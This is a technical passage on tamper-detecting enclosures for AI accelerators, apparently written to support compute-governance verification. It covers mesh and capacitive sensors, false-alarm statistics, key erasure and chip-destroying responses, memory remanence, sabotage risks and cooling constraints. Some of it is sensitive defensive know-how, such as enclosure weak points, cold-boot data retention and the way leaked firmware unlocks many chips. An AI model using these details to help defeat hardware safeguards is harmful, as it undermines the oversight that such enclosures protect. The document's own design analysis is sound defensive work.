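The inertial HSM of Götte and Scheuermann makes a coarse mesh hard to attack by spinning it around the protected computer, which stays still. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, the mesh passes any given point every 60 milliseconds, and a tool has to move with it to manipulate a track. A person rotating with the mesh would experience about 100 times the force of gravity 10 cm from the axis, well beyond what a human can endure.

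A sensor on the mesh measures this centrifugal acceleration, which grows with the square of the speed. Halving the mesh's speed reduces the acceleration to a quarter, so even a cheap sensor can detect the change. In the prototype, an automotive accelerometer took ten readings a second, which after calibration closely matched the values expected from the speed. The mesh also sends its status to the stationary part over an infrared link. Götte and Scheuermann suggest doing this at least every 10 milliseconds.

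Their main claim for powerful computers is better cooling. Because the mesh only has to pass over each point once per turn, it can have long gaps that let air flow directly onto a heatsink. They calculate that this would allow a 600-watt processor, compared with 30 watts behind a conventional resin-covered mesh. Both numbers assume a temperature difference of 60 °C, and neither comes from a test. A 1,200-watt accelerator would need a heatsink twice as good as the one they assume, or liquid cooling, whose pipes would have to enter through the hollow shaft.

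Götte and Scheuermann also expect that an inertial HSM could be much larger than a conventional one, because an ordinary circuit board is good enough for the mesh. Their prototype has room for one or two Raspberry Pis, single-board computers the size of a credit card. It exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute, but it vibrated so they had to clamp it to the workbench. At the same speed, the edge of a mesh large enough for a rack server, about half a metre from the axis, would experience more than 500 times the force of gravity. A round mesh enclosing a square server would also take up at least 57% more floor area than the server itself.

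The enclosure is weakest at the shaft, because the centre of the mesh hardly moves, and Götte and Scheuermann propose extra rotating discs to protect it. The shaft in the prototype is a brass tube 6 mm wide, but an accelerator server would need a much wider opening for its power supply and network cables. They estimate that the motor would use about 10 watts, which is about 0.1% of what eight 1,200-watt accelerators consume. However, the rotating mesh would take up room in a dense rack and add a moving part that can break down.

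### Sensors on the chip

Sensors on the silicon itself can detect an attacker who has already got past the sensors around the chip. Voltage and clock sensors detect brief irregularities that might make the processor skip a security check, while temperature sensors detect extreme cold or heat that could keep memory from being erased properly. These sensors cover only the chip they are on, but add almost no bulk.

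Some on-chip sensors can also detect changes to the package. In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) used the programmable logic of a 16-nanometre AMD chip to measure impedance, the resistance of its wiring to alternating current. Exposing the back of the silicon, which attackers often do before reading or disturbing its circuits, changes the impedance. They compared the average readings at several temperatures and could distinguish the altered chips.

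Detecting an intrusion from changes in supply voltage would be harder on an accelerator. A chip drawing 1,200 watts at 0.8 volts carries a current of 1,500 amperes. In synchronous training, each pause to exchange results can make the current fall and rise again by hundreds of amperes, many times a minute or faster. If the supply path had a resistance of 30 millionths of an ohm, a change of 1,000 amperes would shift the voltage by 30 millivolts, or nearly 4%. A sensor that reacted to smaller dips would raise false alarms during normal work, and raising its threshold enough to prevent them would make it miss some attacks.

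Designers could avoid much of this conflict by giving the circuits that hold the keys their own voltage regulator and clock. A guarantee processor with a steady load of a few watts would be easier to monitor than the accelerator beside it. Its temperature sensor would still need a wide range, because heat from the accelerator would reach it. Sensors on the accelerator's main supply would need to be tested during actual training, because results from a 16-nanometre chip with a far smaller load may not apply to them.

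### Heat, fans and vibration

The four sensors that exist as complete enclosures differ greatly in how closely their tests resembled a data centre:

| Sensor | Time per reading | Power | Protected object | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance mesh | below 0.1 ms (specification) | microwatts | IBM 4765 module | rated for 10 to 35 °C |
| Capacitive cover | 38 ms, or 384 ms at start-up | 0.6 W | board under a 14 × 14 cm cover | −20 to 60 °C, no hot processor inside |
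| Anti-tamper radio | 2.5 s | not stated | rack server | ten days with fans and changing load |
| Rotating mesh | 60 ms per turn | 10 W (estimate) | one or two Raspberry Pis | its own vibration, clamped to a bench |

The radio is the only one of these sensors that has run for days in a server with fans and a changing load. That server had two ordinary processors, so it gave off a small fraction of the heat of an eight-accelerator machine, and it was air-cooled. Staat and colleagues did not test the radio with pumps, moving coolant or the vibration of a full rack. They also did not test humidity, mechanical shocks or the wider range of temperatures that a server meets in transport.

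For the rotating mesh, Götte and Scheuermann argue that ordinary vibration could not cause a false alarm. Even the strongest earthquakes rarely exceed a tenth of the force of gravity, and the sensor on the mesh constantly measures about a hundred times that force. This reasoning is convincing for an alarm that reacts only when the speed falls by half, but less so for the more sensitive alarm they would prefer because it could react to the first touch.

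### Does battery power still limit sensitivity?

A conventional HSM has to monitor its mesh even when it is unplugged, often for years, so its sensor has to run on a few microwatts. Obermaier and Immler argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) that such a small power budget conflicts with measuring sensitively enough to detect tampering. Precise readings need amplifiers, signal processing and repeated measurements, which all use energy. They recommend PUF enclosures because these need no battery while the device is off.

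A 100 watt-hour laptop battery could in theory power the 5-microwatt resistance sensor for more than 2,000 years, though it would fail from age long before then. The same battery would power the capacitive cover for a week and the rotating mesh for ten hours. If the cover took one reading a second and slept in between, it would use about 23 milliwatts on average and the battery would last six months, but an attacker would have up to a second before the next reading.

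A running data centre has enough power to avoid this conflict. The capacitive cover's 0.6 watts are 0.05% of the power of a 1,200-watt accelerator, and 100,000 covers would need only 60 kilowatts. Designers can therefore choose a precise sensor and read it continuously. Mains power only partly removes the need for batteries, because the owner controls the supply and could switch it off before opening the enclosure. Staat and colleagues insist that even a temporary loss of power must count as a loss of integrity, since someone may have altered the monitor during the outage. A design that follows this rule needs either a backup battery that covers every outage or a PUF that can check the enclosure when the power returns.

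Obermaier and Immler's argument still holds for shipping and storage. A battery-backed device has to leave the factory with its sensor active, and transport exposes it to shocks and temperatures that may trigger an alarm. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically ship such devices by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. Götte and Scheuermann say a rotating mesh would need the equivalent of five to ten laptop batteries for a 48-hour delivery, and they suggest powered containers like those used for refrigerated goods for longer journeys. These measures may be acceptable for individual HSMs, but they would be a considerable burden for a shipment of thousands of accelerators, some of which will sit in a warehouse as spares.

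If the manufacturer instead shipped the accelerators without secrets and activated the sensors on arrival, someone could alter the hardware on the way, and the altered state would become the sensors' reference. A PUF avoids this problem because the factory has already measured the intact cover. However, a PUF gives an attacker unlimited time to work on the unpowered device, so the start-up reading has to be the most sensitive one. A delay of 0.4 seconds at each start does not matter in a data centre, and no secrets are exposed until the check is complete. The hybrid of Immler and colleagues is therefore the best match in principle for hardware that spends weeks in transit and years on mains power, although nobody has yet shown that it works at the size and temperature of an accelerator server.

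### Latency against false alarms

Readings vary even when nobody has touched the enclosure. The threshold has to be high enough that random noise almost never crosses it, yet low enough that an intrusion does. If the sensor takes readings often, the chance of noise crossing the threshold on any one reading has to be very small.

Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 enclosure-years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so 1,000 enclosure-years contain about 3.2 × 10¹³ readings. Only one of them may cross the threshold by chance, which gives a permitted probability per reading of

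p = 1 / (1,000 × 3.16 × 10⁷ × 1,000) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and each reading is independent of the others, the threshold has to be about 7.5σ above the normal value, where σ, the standard deviation, measures the typical size of the noise. An intrusion that changes the reading by only 5σ would usually go undetected.

Averaging *n* independent readings reduces the noise from σ to σ/√*n*, which makes smaller changes detectable, but each result takes *n* times as long to obtain. Averaging four readings, for example, halves the noise and quadruples the delay. Averaging also leaves fewer values per year that could trigger a false alarm, so the threshold can be slightly lower relative to the noise while keeping the false-alarm rate the same. The table holds that rate at one per 1,000 enclosure-years.

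| Readings averaged | Delay | Threshold, in σ of a single reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ms | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 ms | 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 ms | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 ms | 0.7 |

An intrusion that shifts the reading exactly to the threshold has only an even chance of raising an alarm in any one average. For a 99.9% chance, the shift has to exceed the threshold by about three standard deviations of the average, which means a change of about 10.6σ with single readings and about 5.2σ with averages of four. An intrusion that begins halfway through an average may not show up fully until the end of the next one.

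Measurements on the capacitive cover in a temperature-controlled room closely match the square-root rule. The electronic noise was 130 units in a single pass. Averaging ten passes reduced it to 39, and averaging twenty reduced it to 29. The rule predicts 41 and 29.

Heat and fans shift consecutive readings together. In Staat and colleagues' server, the radio signal rose and fell with the processors' three-hour load cycle, and averaging for a few seconds cannot remove such a slow change. The system has to measure the temperature or load and correct for it, ignore the affected frequencies, or tolerate the whole range of normal variation. The 7.5σ threshold is therefore only a minimum, and adding it to the expected drift would be safer than assuming that all variation is random.

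A sensor can run fast, coarse checks alongside slow, precise averages. A cut track changes the reading so much that a single measurement can detect it, even with a very high threshold. A careful repair changes the reading much less, and detecting it may take hundreds of milliseconds of averaging, but the repair also takes the attacker much longer to make. The capacitive cover already combines the two methods. Each additional check can raise its own false alarms, so the thresholds have to rise a little. If a sensor compares 128 values at each of its 1,000 readings a second, the threshold for each value has to increase from 7.5σ to a little over 8σ.

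The hardest part is proving that the false-alarm rate is as low as the calculation suggests. If an enclosure runs for a given period without a false alarm, the true rate is below about three per period of that length, with 95% confidence. Ten days without a false alarm would therefore have ruled out only rates above about 110 a year, even if Staat and colleagues had fixed their threshold in advance. To demonstrate a rate below one per 1,000 enclosure-years, a manufacturer would have to run 3,000 enclosures for a year under real workloads without a false alarm.

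## What happens after an alarm: erased keys, disabled chips and the cost of false alarms

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what the device does after each one. A pause may lose a few seconds of work, but a chip that has destroyed its own circuits can't be used again.

### From a pause to a destroyed chip

The mildest response is to report the alarm and pause the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that fails to send it on schedule. A guarantee processor can enforce the pause by blocking data on its way to the accelerator. Blocking data requires almost no stored energy, and a firmware update might be enough to add this ability to some existing hardware. The operator can lift the pause after a check, but so can an intruder who has taken control of the guarantee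 processor.

A stronger response is zeroization, which means erasing the device's secret keys. A typical key is 256 bits long, so a circuit can overwrite it within microseconds, using far less than a thousandth of a joule. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping secret keys in protected, battery-powered registers that the device can wipe when it detects tampering. An added security module can work this way, but a key that the manufacturer burned into the accelerator's silicon is harder to erase. After a false alarm, a trusted party has to install new keys, unless a physical unclonable function (PUF) can regenerate the old ones.

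The erased key may also be one that the accelerator needs to start up. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting this boot key or the calibration constants that a chip's input and output circuits need. A chip that is already running may not need the boot key until its next start, so the tamper response also has to force a reset.

One-time fuses and antifuses disable the circuits themselves. A surge of current breaks the connection in a fuse, while a high voltage permanently creates one in an antifuse. Petrie and colleagues propose scattering thousands or millions of these devices through the chip and designing components such as the multiplication circuits to stop working once the devices are triggered. They favour antifuses, buried far from the chip's surface, but leave open whether an automated focused ion beam, a tool for editing finished circuits, could repair them quickly. Manufacturers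 cannot add these devices to existing chips.

Suppose setting one antifuse takes 5 volts and 1 milliampere for 10 microseconds. Setting a million would take only 0.05 joules, which a small capacitor can hold, but setting them one after another would take ten seconds. Setting 1,000 at a time would reduce this to 10 milliseconds and require 1 ampere.

A larger capacitor could instead send a damaging voltage into critical parts of the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it requires only fairly simple additions to the circuit board. However, an accelerator's power supply is built to carry very large currents, so it may absorb much of the surge. For example, pushing 5,000 amperes through the chip at 3 volts for 100 microseconds would take 1.5 joules. The surge might also destroy some circuits and leave others working, so designers would have to test which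 circuits survive.

The most drastic response is to destroy the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. O'Gara and colleagues describe coating its surface with a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive material, which a capacitor inside the enclosure ignites. Most of the destructive energy comes from the chemical reaction. They also mention acid and a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip. A manufacturer could add a reactive layer during packaging without redesigning the die, and the result is unambiguous. However, Petrie and colleagues warn that this would complicate manufacturing and might create safety hazards.

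There seem to be no published tests of these disablement methods on an AI accelerator, so the times and energies below are rough estimates.

| Response | Time once triggered | Stored energy | Retrofit | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report and pause | milliseconds | almost none | often, through firmware or an added processor | yes |
| Erase keys | microseconds | far below 0.001 J | yes, if an added module holds the keys | with new keys or a PUF |
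| Erase boot key | microseconds, plus a reset | far below 0.001 J | only if the chip can be locked to the key | with a copy of what the key protected |
| Set antifuses | about 10 ms | about 0.05 J | no | no known quick method |
| Capacitor discharge | below 1 ms | a few joules | yes, on the circuit board | no, but damage may be partial |
| Reactive layer | probably milliseconds | below 1 J for ignition | only during packaging | no |

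### Outrunning the intruder

The response succeeds only if

detection time + response time < intruder's time.

Suppose an intruder needs two seconds from the first disturbance a sensor could detect to reach the keys or disable the response. The anti-tamper radio takes 2.5 seconds to produce a result, so it would be too slow however fast the response is. A resistance mesh that raises an alarm within 0.1 milliseconds would leave plenty of time even for antifuses. For the responses in the table, the choice of sensor therefore usually matters more than the speed of the response.

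The energy for the response has to be stored inside the enclosure, because an intruder may cut the power first. O'Gara and colleagues propose several layers of batteries. If someone removed a large battery outside the enclosure, a smaller one inside would power a response after a delay long enough for normal maintenance. Capacitors could also trigger the response if a battery ran down faster than expected.

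An intruder might also try to cut the connection between the sensor and the circuit that responds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest distributing sensors through the enclosure and letting each trigger the response independently. This removes the single point of failure, but any one faulty sensor can then set off a false alarm.

### Clearing the memory

Erasing the keys leaves the model's weights in HBM. Overwriting all 80 GB of an H100's HBM at about 3,000 GB/s takes at least 27 milliseconds, which is thousands of times longer than erasing a key but still short compared with most physical intrusions. The greater difficulty is keeping the processor working during the attack. At 700 watts, it would use about 19 joules in that time, far more than the antifuses need.

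Switching off the power does not immediately erase the data in HBM. HBM is a form of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a small electric charge. According to *CODIC* (2021), the charge can last for seconds or even minutes without power. Cold makes it last longer. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment in which a chip at −50 °C kept 99.9% of its data for minutes. An intruder can't unplug HBM like an ordinary memory module, because it is bonded into the accelerator's package, but this makes the data harder to read, not impossible.

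Memory could also erase its own contents. *Dataplant* (2019) proposes reusing the circuits that normally refresh its stored charges, which would destroy all the data in 64 milliseconds, or 32 in low-power memory. The later *CODIC* design also works through the memory row by row and accepts no other commands until it has finished. Both start erasing when the memory is switched on, without help from a processor that an attacker might control. They would stop someone from restarting stolen memory and reading it, but they do not clear memory that stays powered during an intrusion. To clear that memory too, an alarm signal would have to start the same process, and memory makers would have to build that capability into HBM.

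Unmodified DRAM can already do part of the erasing. *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* (2024) tested commands that overwrite up to 32 rows at once. But a memory controller has to send these commands, so it must stay powered and trustworthy until the erasing is finished.

If all the data in HBM were encrypted with one key, erasing that key would make the weights unreadable within microseconds, without overwriting all 80 GB. But every read and write would have to pass through encryption circuits.

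Accounts differ on whether Nvidia's newest confidential-computing hardware encrypts HBM. *CloakLM* (2026) says that Hopper and Blackwell chips control access to HBM but store the weights there unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the Blackwell B100 encrypts HBM, but no cloud provider then offered that chip in confidential mode, so the claim did not come from a test. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says data in GPU memory is protected, but specifies encryption only for the processor's host memory and the links. Access control does little to stop someone who can read the memory physically, so the designer of an enclosure should assume that the weights in HBM are readable until Nvidia shows otherwise.

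### Protecting secrets or preventing use

O'Gara and colleagues observe that information is generally easier to protect than functionality, because a device can delete it. If the aim is to keep a model or private key from being stolen, erasing it is enough, and destroying the chip adds little.

An accelerator whose keys have been erased can still multiply matrices. It can no longer sign its "all OK" signal or an attestation, so the other parties to an agreement would notice that it had dropped out. But an openly adversarial owner could still use it in an unmonitored cluster unless the tamper response had also disabled the chip.

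To disable a chip after tampering, the manufacturer can encrypt its firmware and design the chip to destroy the decryption key when someone tampers with it. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker needs to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all of its devices, and that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. If a state spent $10 million to get a copy and used it on 100,000 accelerators, the cost would be $100 per chip. If antifuses disabled the chips instead, the state would have to repair each one separately.

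Calibration constants are somewhat better if they differ from chip to chip, since a leaked set then works on only one chip, though a well-equipped owner might be able to measure them again. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest putting sensitive functions into reprogrammable logic and deleting its configuration after an alarm. But if every chip used the same configuration, one leaked copy would work on all of them.

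### What false alarms cost a cluster

Petrie and colleagues list a tolerable false-alarm rate among their design constraints, but set no figure. A simple formula gives an idea of what it would have to be. If a synchronous training job uses *N* enclosures, each raises *r* false alarms a year, and each alarm stops the job for *T* years, then

share of the year lost ≈ *N* × *r* × *T*.

A cluster of 100,000 enclosures, with one accelerator each and one false alarm per 1,000 enclosure-years, would have 100 false alarms a year. If each alarm stopped the job for 30 minutes, the cluster would lose 50 hours, or about 0.6% of the year. If each alarm destroyed the accelerator instead, the owner would lose 0.1% of the fleet every year, as well as the time needed to restart.

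Thirty minutes is a cautious assumption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that restarting a job of about that size at Meta took up to ten minutes, even after much optimisation. Less optimised systems can be slower. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case where setting up the network connections alone took 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs. Somebody may also have to check the alarm before the job resumes.

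Salpekar and colleagues reduced the stall to three minutes by dividing the cluster into groups that each train a complete copy of the model. When one accelerator fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. The table shows how much this would help with false alarms in a cluster of 100,000 enclosures.

| False alarms per enclosure | Alarms a year | Year lost at 30 min each | At 10 min | At 3 min | Fleet lost a year if each alarm destroys |
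|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 years | 100 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| One in 100 years | 1,000 | 5.7% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1% |
| One in 10 years | 10,000 | 57% | 19% | 5.7% | 10% |

If each false alarm causes a 30-minute stop, even one false alarm per 100 enclosure-years reduces throughput by more than 4.8%, the loss that corresponds to Petrie and Aarne's limit for protection required by regulation.

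The last row looks worse once ordinary hardware failures are included. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. Another 100 stoppages a year from false alarms would hardly matter, but 10,000 would shorten the average interval between stoppages to about 13 minutes. With ten-minute restarts, the share of time spent training would then fall from 44% to about 25%. If each false alarm took 30 minutes, alarms and failures together would take more hours than there are in a year, and the job could hardly run.

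Inference is much less sensitive than training to alarms that only interrupt work. If each alarm stops a group of eight accelerators for half an hour, 100 alarms use up 400 of the cluster's 876 million accelerator-hours, less than a millionth. Destructive alarms remove 0.1% of the fleet, the same as in training.

### Alarms with a common cause

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but a cooling failure, an earthquake or a power cut could set off thousands at once. Suppose an event that triggers every enclosure in the cluster has a one in 200 chance of happening each year. If the response is destructive, the expected loss is 0.5% of the cluster's chips a year, five times the loss from independent alarms, and all the chips would be lost at once.

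The 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues would set the antifuses after a power loss as well as a tamper alarm. Batteries serve as a safeguard, but a blackout that outlasted them would disable every accelerator in the building. Erasing keys instead would avoid this, but an openly adversarial owner could wait for the batteries to run down and then open chips that no longer have the power to respond.

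The best compromise is probably a battery that lasts much longer than any plausible blackout. A small one could keep a resistance mesh running for years. The device could warn the owner long before the charge ran out and destroy the chip only if nobody restored the power. More sensitive sensors would have to sleep while the device ran on its battery, which would give a careful intruder a better chance.

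### Pause first, destroy later

A graded response first pauses the accelerator, then destroys the chip only if a second, independent sensor confirms the intrusion. Suppose an enclosure has two sensors, and each raises one false alarm every ten years. An alarm from either one pauses the accelerator for five seconds while the other takes a fresh reading. In a cluster of 100,000 enclosures, false alarms would cause 20,000 pauses a year, but these would total only about 28 hours, or 0.3% of the year, because the job can wait instead of restarting.

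The training software must not treat a silent accelerator as a failed one. Five seconds of silence seems manageable, since a normal training step in Meta's experiments took about 20 seconds.

If the two sensors' false alarms are independent, they will rarely occur within five seconds of each other. If each sensor gives false alarms at a rate *r* and the window is *w*, such coincidences happen at a rate of about 2*r*²*w* per enclosure. In the example, the whole cluster would lose one accelerator this way about every 3,000 years. In practice, heat or vibration can disturb both sensors. If just one false alarm in 1,000 affected both, the cluster would lose 20 accelerators a year, which is still only 0.02% of the fleet. To make these shared false alarms less likely, the two sensors should measure different physical properties.

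The drawback is that an intruder gains up to five seconds and can prevent the chip's destruction by defeating only one of the two sensors. If each sensor independently detects 95% of intrusions, both will detect the same intrusion only 90% of the time. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree raises this to 99.3%. However, a skilled intruder will look for a method that two of them miss, so the real figure could be much lower. A sensor that gives no reading during the pause should count as a vote for destruction, because otherwise the intruder could disable it.

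A PUF enclosure can shorten the risky period for some secrets. At the first alarm, the device could erase its long-term private key but keep the temporary keys for current traffic. If the cover is intact, the device can rebuild the private key from a new measurement, which takes the device built by Immler and colleagues about 0.4 seconds. A false alarm then causes only a pause, and an intruder no longer has five seconds to reach the most valuable key. Unencrypted weights in HBM would stay exposed for the full five seconds. A company worried about theft might therefore prefer to clear them immediately and accept a restart after each false alarm, while a treaty that covers only future use could allow the delay.

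### Sabotage through the trigger

A mechanism that can disable an accelerator could also be used against its owner. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers might misuse enforcement mechanisms to disrupt legitimate AI work. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 enclosure-years, disabling a whole cluster at once would destroy as many accelerators as 1,000 years of false alarms. A state might hesitate to install such a mechanism if it thought a rival could trigger it during a crisis.

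Petrie and Aarne consider whether a state helping with the design might hide a backdoor triggered by a signal or a timer. The backdoor could also cause subtle errors instead of an obvious shutdown, as the Stuxnet malware did when it sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues reply that tamper detection and response would be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. This protects well against hackers, who could take over the guarantee processor but still not reach the antifuses. They could block the accelerators, but the owner could recover from that. Separation also limits graded responses, because a distant inspector cannot confirm an alarm before the device destroys the chip. The device could safely accept a signed message that ends a pause, as long as no message can trigger destruction.

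To guard against hidden backdoors, the designers would publish the design, and the parties could compare randomly selected devices with it. This should work fairly well for a simple response circuit on the board, but it is less convincing for antifuses spread through a leading accelerator, because nobody can fully examine such a chip without destroying it.

Another option is to use processors from several manufacturers, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that this may let a single compromised processor sabotage the chip. Requiring two of three processors to agree would prevent this, but it would also make it easier for an intruder to block a genuine response, because disabling two would be enough. Letting any one component trigger the response gives the most protection against intruders but also the greatest risk of sabotage.

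A saboteur may not need access to the electronics. Heat, vibration, radio interference or a long power cut might set off tamper sensors across an entire hall, and a self-contained trigger would respond as it would to a real intrusion. Designers can reduce this danger by letting such readings cause only a pause and reserving destruction for physical damage to the enclosure, such as a severed mesh track. A saboteur would then have to damage each enclosure separately to destroy the accelerators, which is hardly more efficient than smashing them directly.

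## Removing heat through a sealed boundary

The sensors and alarm circuits described so far use little power, but the accelerator turns almost all of its electricity into heat. That heat has to cross the enclosure wall as fast as the chip produces it, or the chip will get hotter until it has to slow down.

### From temperature to clock speed

The temperature of a running chip settles at

T(chip) = T(coolant) + P × R,

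where P is the chip's power in watts and R is the total thermal resistance between its circuits and the coolant, in degrees per watt. At its temperature limit, the chip lowers its clock frequency, and usually its voltage too, until P is small enough. A protective layer adds to R, so it reduces the power that the chip can sustain.

*Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, reports that the company's newest servers accept coolant at up to 45 °C and discharge it at about 55 °C. Suppose a 1,200-watt chip running at full power with 45 °C coolant just reaches its temperature limit of 90 °C. The thermal resistance between chip and coolant is then (90 − 45)/1,200 = 0.0375 °C per watt. A layer that adds 3 °C at full power raises this to 0.04 °C per watt, and the chip can sustain only 45/0.04 = 1,125 watts.

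How much speed a chip loses when its power is reduced depends on whether its voltage can also be lowered. Switching power is proportional to frequency times the square of voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to frequency, power varies with the cube of frequency, so a 6% cut in power reduces speed by only about 2%. If the voltage is already at its minimum, speed falls by the full 6%.

| Temperature added at full power | Sustainable power | Speed lost if voltage falls too | Speed lost at fixed voltage |
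|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1,174 W | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 3 °C | 1,125 W | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| 10 °C | 982 W | 6.5% | 18% |
| 30 °C | 720 W | 16% | 40% |

These estimates overstate the loss for a chip that normally runs below its temperature limit, because the first few degrees of warming do not slow it. Parker writes that the processors run at full performance with 45 °C coolant, but gives no figure for the remaining margin.

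The operator can also compensate with colder coolant. Parker cites an industry estimate that each degree of warmer water saves about 4% of a chiller plant's energy costs. By that rule, coolant 10 °C colder would need 40 to 50% more cooling energy. If cooling used 5% of a site's electricity, the extra would be 2 to 2.5% of the total. Nvidia expects a 100-megawatt site to run 40,000 of its Rubin chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026), so 2% of the electricity would run 800 chips. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than the loss from letting every chip slow down by 6.5% or more. In a cool climate, outdoor air might provide the colder coolant with almost no extra energy.

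### Why a polymer mesh cannot sit on the chip

The resistance of a flat layer is its thickness *t* divided by its conductivity *k* and its area *A*, so the layer adds

ΔT = P × *t* / (*k* × *A*).

Take a 1,200-watt chip with 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, and put a polymer mesh 0.1 mm thick between it and the cooler. With a conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre and degree (W/mK), typical of circuit board, the mesh would add

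1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.3 × 0.0016) = 250 °C.

In the example above, the chip could then sustain only about 180 watts. The same thickness of silicon would add less than 1 °C.

Some polymers conduct heat even less well. *Tamper-Proof Electronic Packages with Two-Phase Dielectric Fluid* (Campbell, David and colleagues, 2017), an IBM patent application, lists Kapton and PVDF as possible films for a security mesh. Ordinary Kapton has a thermal conductivity of about 0.12 W/mK. The copper tracks in a mesh carry little heat through it, because they run along the layer and the heat has to cross the polymer around them. The table uses typical conductivities.

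| Material, 0.1 mm thick | Conductivity (W/mK) | Temperature added at 1,200 W |
|---|---|---|
| Kapton film | 0.12 | 625 °C |
| Circuit board | 0.3 | 250 °C |
| Good thermal paste | 5 | 15 °C |
| Stainless steel | 15 | 5 °C |
| Silicon at operating temperature | about 100 | 0.75 °C |
| Copper | 400 | 0.2 °C |

A layer of this thickness needs a thermal conductivity of at least 75 W/mK to add no more than 1 °C. That leaves silicon, metals such as copper and aluminium, and a few ceramics such as aluminium nitride. The sensor's wires also need insulation, but only a very thin film. One micrometre of silicon dioxide adds about 0.5 °C, and the same thickness of circuit-board polymer adds 2.5 °C.

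Copper columns could also carry heat through a polymer mesh. If they filled 10% of the area, the mesh would add only about 2 °C. But the tracks would have to run around the columns, which would leave gaps in the coverage.

### A thin layer under the cooler

A silicon or metal sensing layer could form the boundary between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block through which the coolant flows. Petrie and Aarne list this option and note that the layer must be very thin and very conductive. All the plumbing then stays outside, so a technician can replace a leaking cold plate without opening the enclosure, and the pumps need no extra power.

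The joint may raise the chip's temperature more than the layer itself does. A film of thermal paste 0.05 mm thick adds about 7.5 °C, ten times as much as the silicon it attaches, while solder of the same thickness adds less than 1 °C. A soldered layer might therefore add 1 to 2 °C in total, and a pasted one 8 to 9 °C. Solder suits a layer that the manufacturer adds during packaging, but it would be difficult to use on chips already in service.

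The layer would also be nearly as hot as the chip, and its temperature would change with the workload. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that when an enclosure produces a key, the error correction has to tolerate environmental changes without also hiding an attack. Immler and colleagues tested their capacitive cover up to 60 °C, well below the temperature of a busy accelerator.

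*Heat dissipation for a chip protected by an anti-tamper background* (Fairchild, Hagen and colleagues, 2015) is a patent that describes a design without the extra layer. The heat sink passes through an opening in the sensing shield to touch the chip. This adds no thermal resistance, but only solid metal protects the back of the chip, so the device would need another sensor to detect someone removing the heat sink or drilling through it.

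### Chip and cooler behind the same wall

If the cooler is also inside the enclosure, the heat can spread out before it reaches the wall. In a 6-kilowatt server tray, for example, a 45 by 76 cm lid has about 200 times the area of the silicon in one accelerator. The 0.1 mm polymer mesh that would add 250 °C on the chip adds only about 6 °C on the lid. An ordinary security mesh is therefore usable if one component spreads the heat evenly across the lid and another removes it from the outside.

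Campbell and colleagues propose spreading the heat with a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The liquid boils on the hot components, and the vapour condenses on the inside of the wall or on metal fins. The heat then passes through the mesh and the wall. This design needs no pump and no openings in the wall for coolant.

The same liquid acts as a sensor. In a sealed space that contains only a liquid and its vapour, the temperature determines the pressure. Piercing the wall lets vapour out or air in, so the pressure no longer matches the temperature. A detector measures both and raises an alarm if the mismatch is too large. A change in workload should cause fewer false alarms than with a resistance mesh because temperature and pressure rise together. However, a slowly ageing seal would also let air in, and the detector could not easily distinguish this from an attack.

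The design was for cryptographic cards, and an accelerator is much harder to cool this way. The accelerator in the example gives off 75 watts per square centimetre, but a plain surface in such liquids can typically shed only about 20. Above that limit, vapour covers the surface and its temperature rises sharply. Each chip would need a finned or porous metal plate with several times the chip's own area. A related patent, *Tamper-Respondent Assemblies with Porous Heat Transfer Element(s)* by Higby, Busby and colleagues, combines porous parts with a pressure sensor.

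Blowing air over the outside of the lid would not remove enough heat either. At a typical heat transfer coefficient of 50 W/m²·K, the lid would have to be 350 °C hotter than the air, so it needs its own water cooling. Campbell and colleagues also describe an external condenser connected by two tubes, but this loses the advantage of an unbroken wall.

### Water and air compared

Any other design has to carry the heat out with a moving fluid. The necessary flow is

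flow = P / (heat capacity per litre × temperature rise).

A litre of water absorbs about 4,180 joules per degree, and a litre of air about 1.2. For a 6-kilowatt tray and a rise of 10 °C, this gives:

| | Water | Air |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 0.14 litres a second | 500 litres a second |
| Speed assumed | 2 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Size of each opening | a hole 1 cm wide | 1,000 cm² |
| Pressure assumed | 100,000 Pa | 500 Pa |
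| Pump or fan power at 50% efficiency | 29 W | 500 W |

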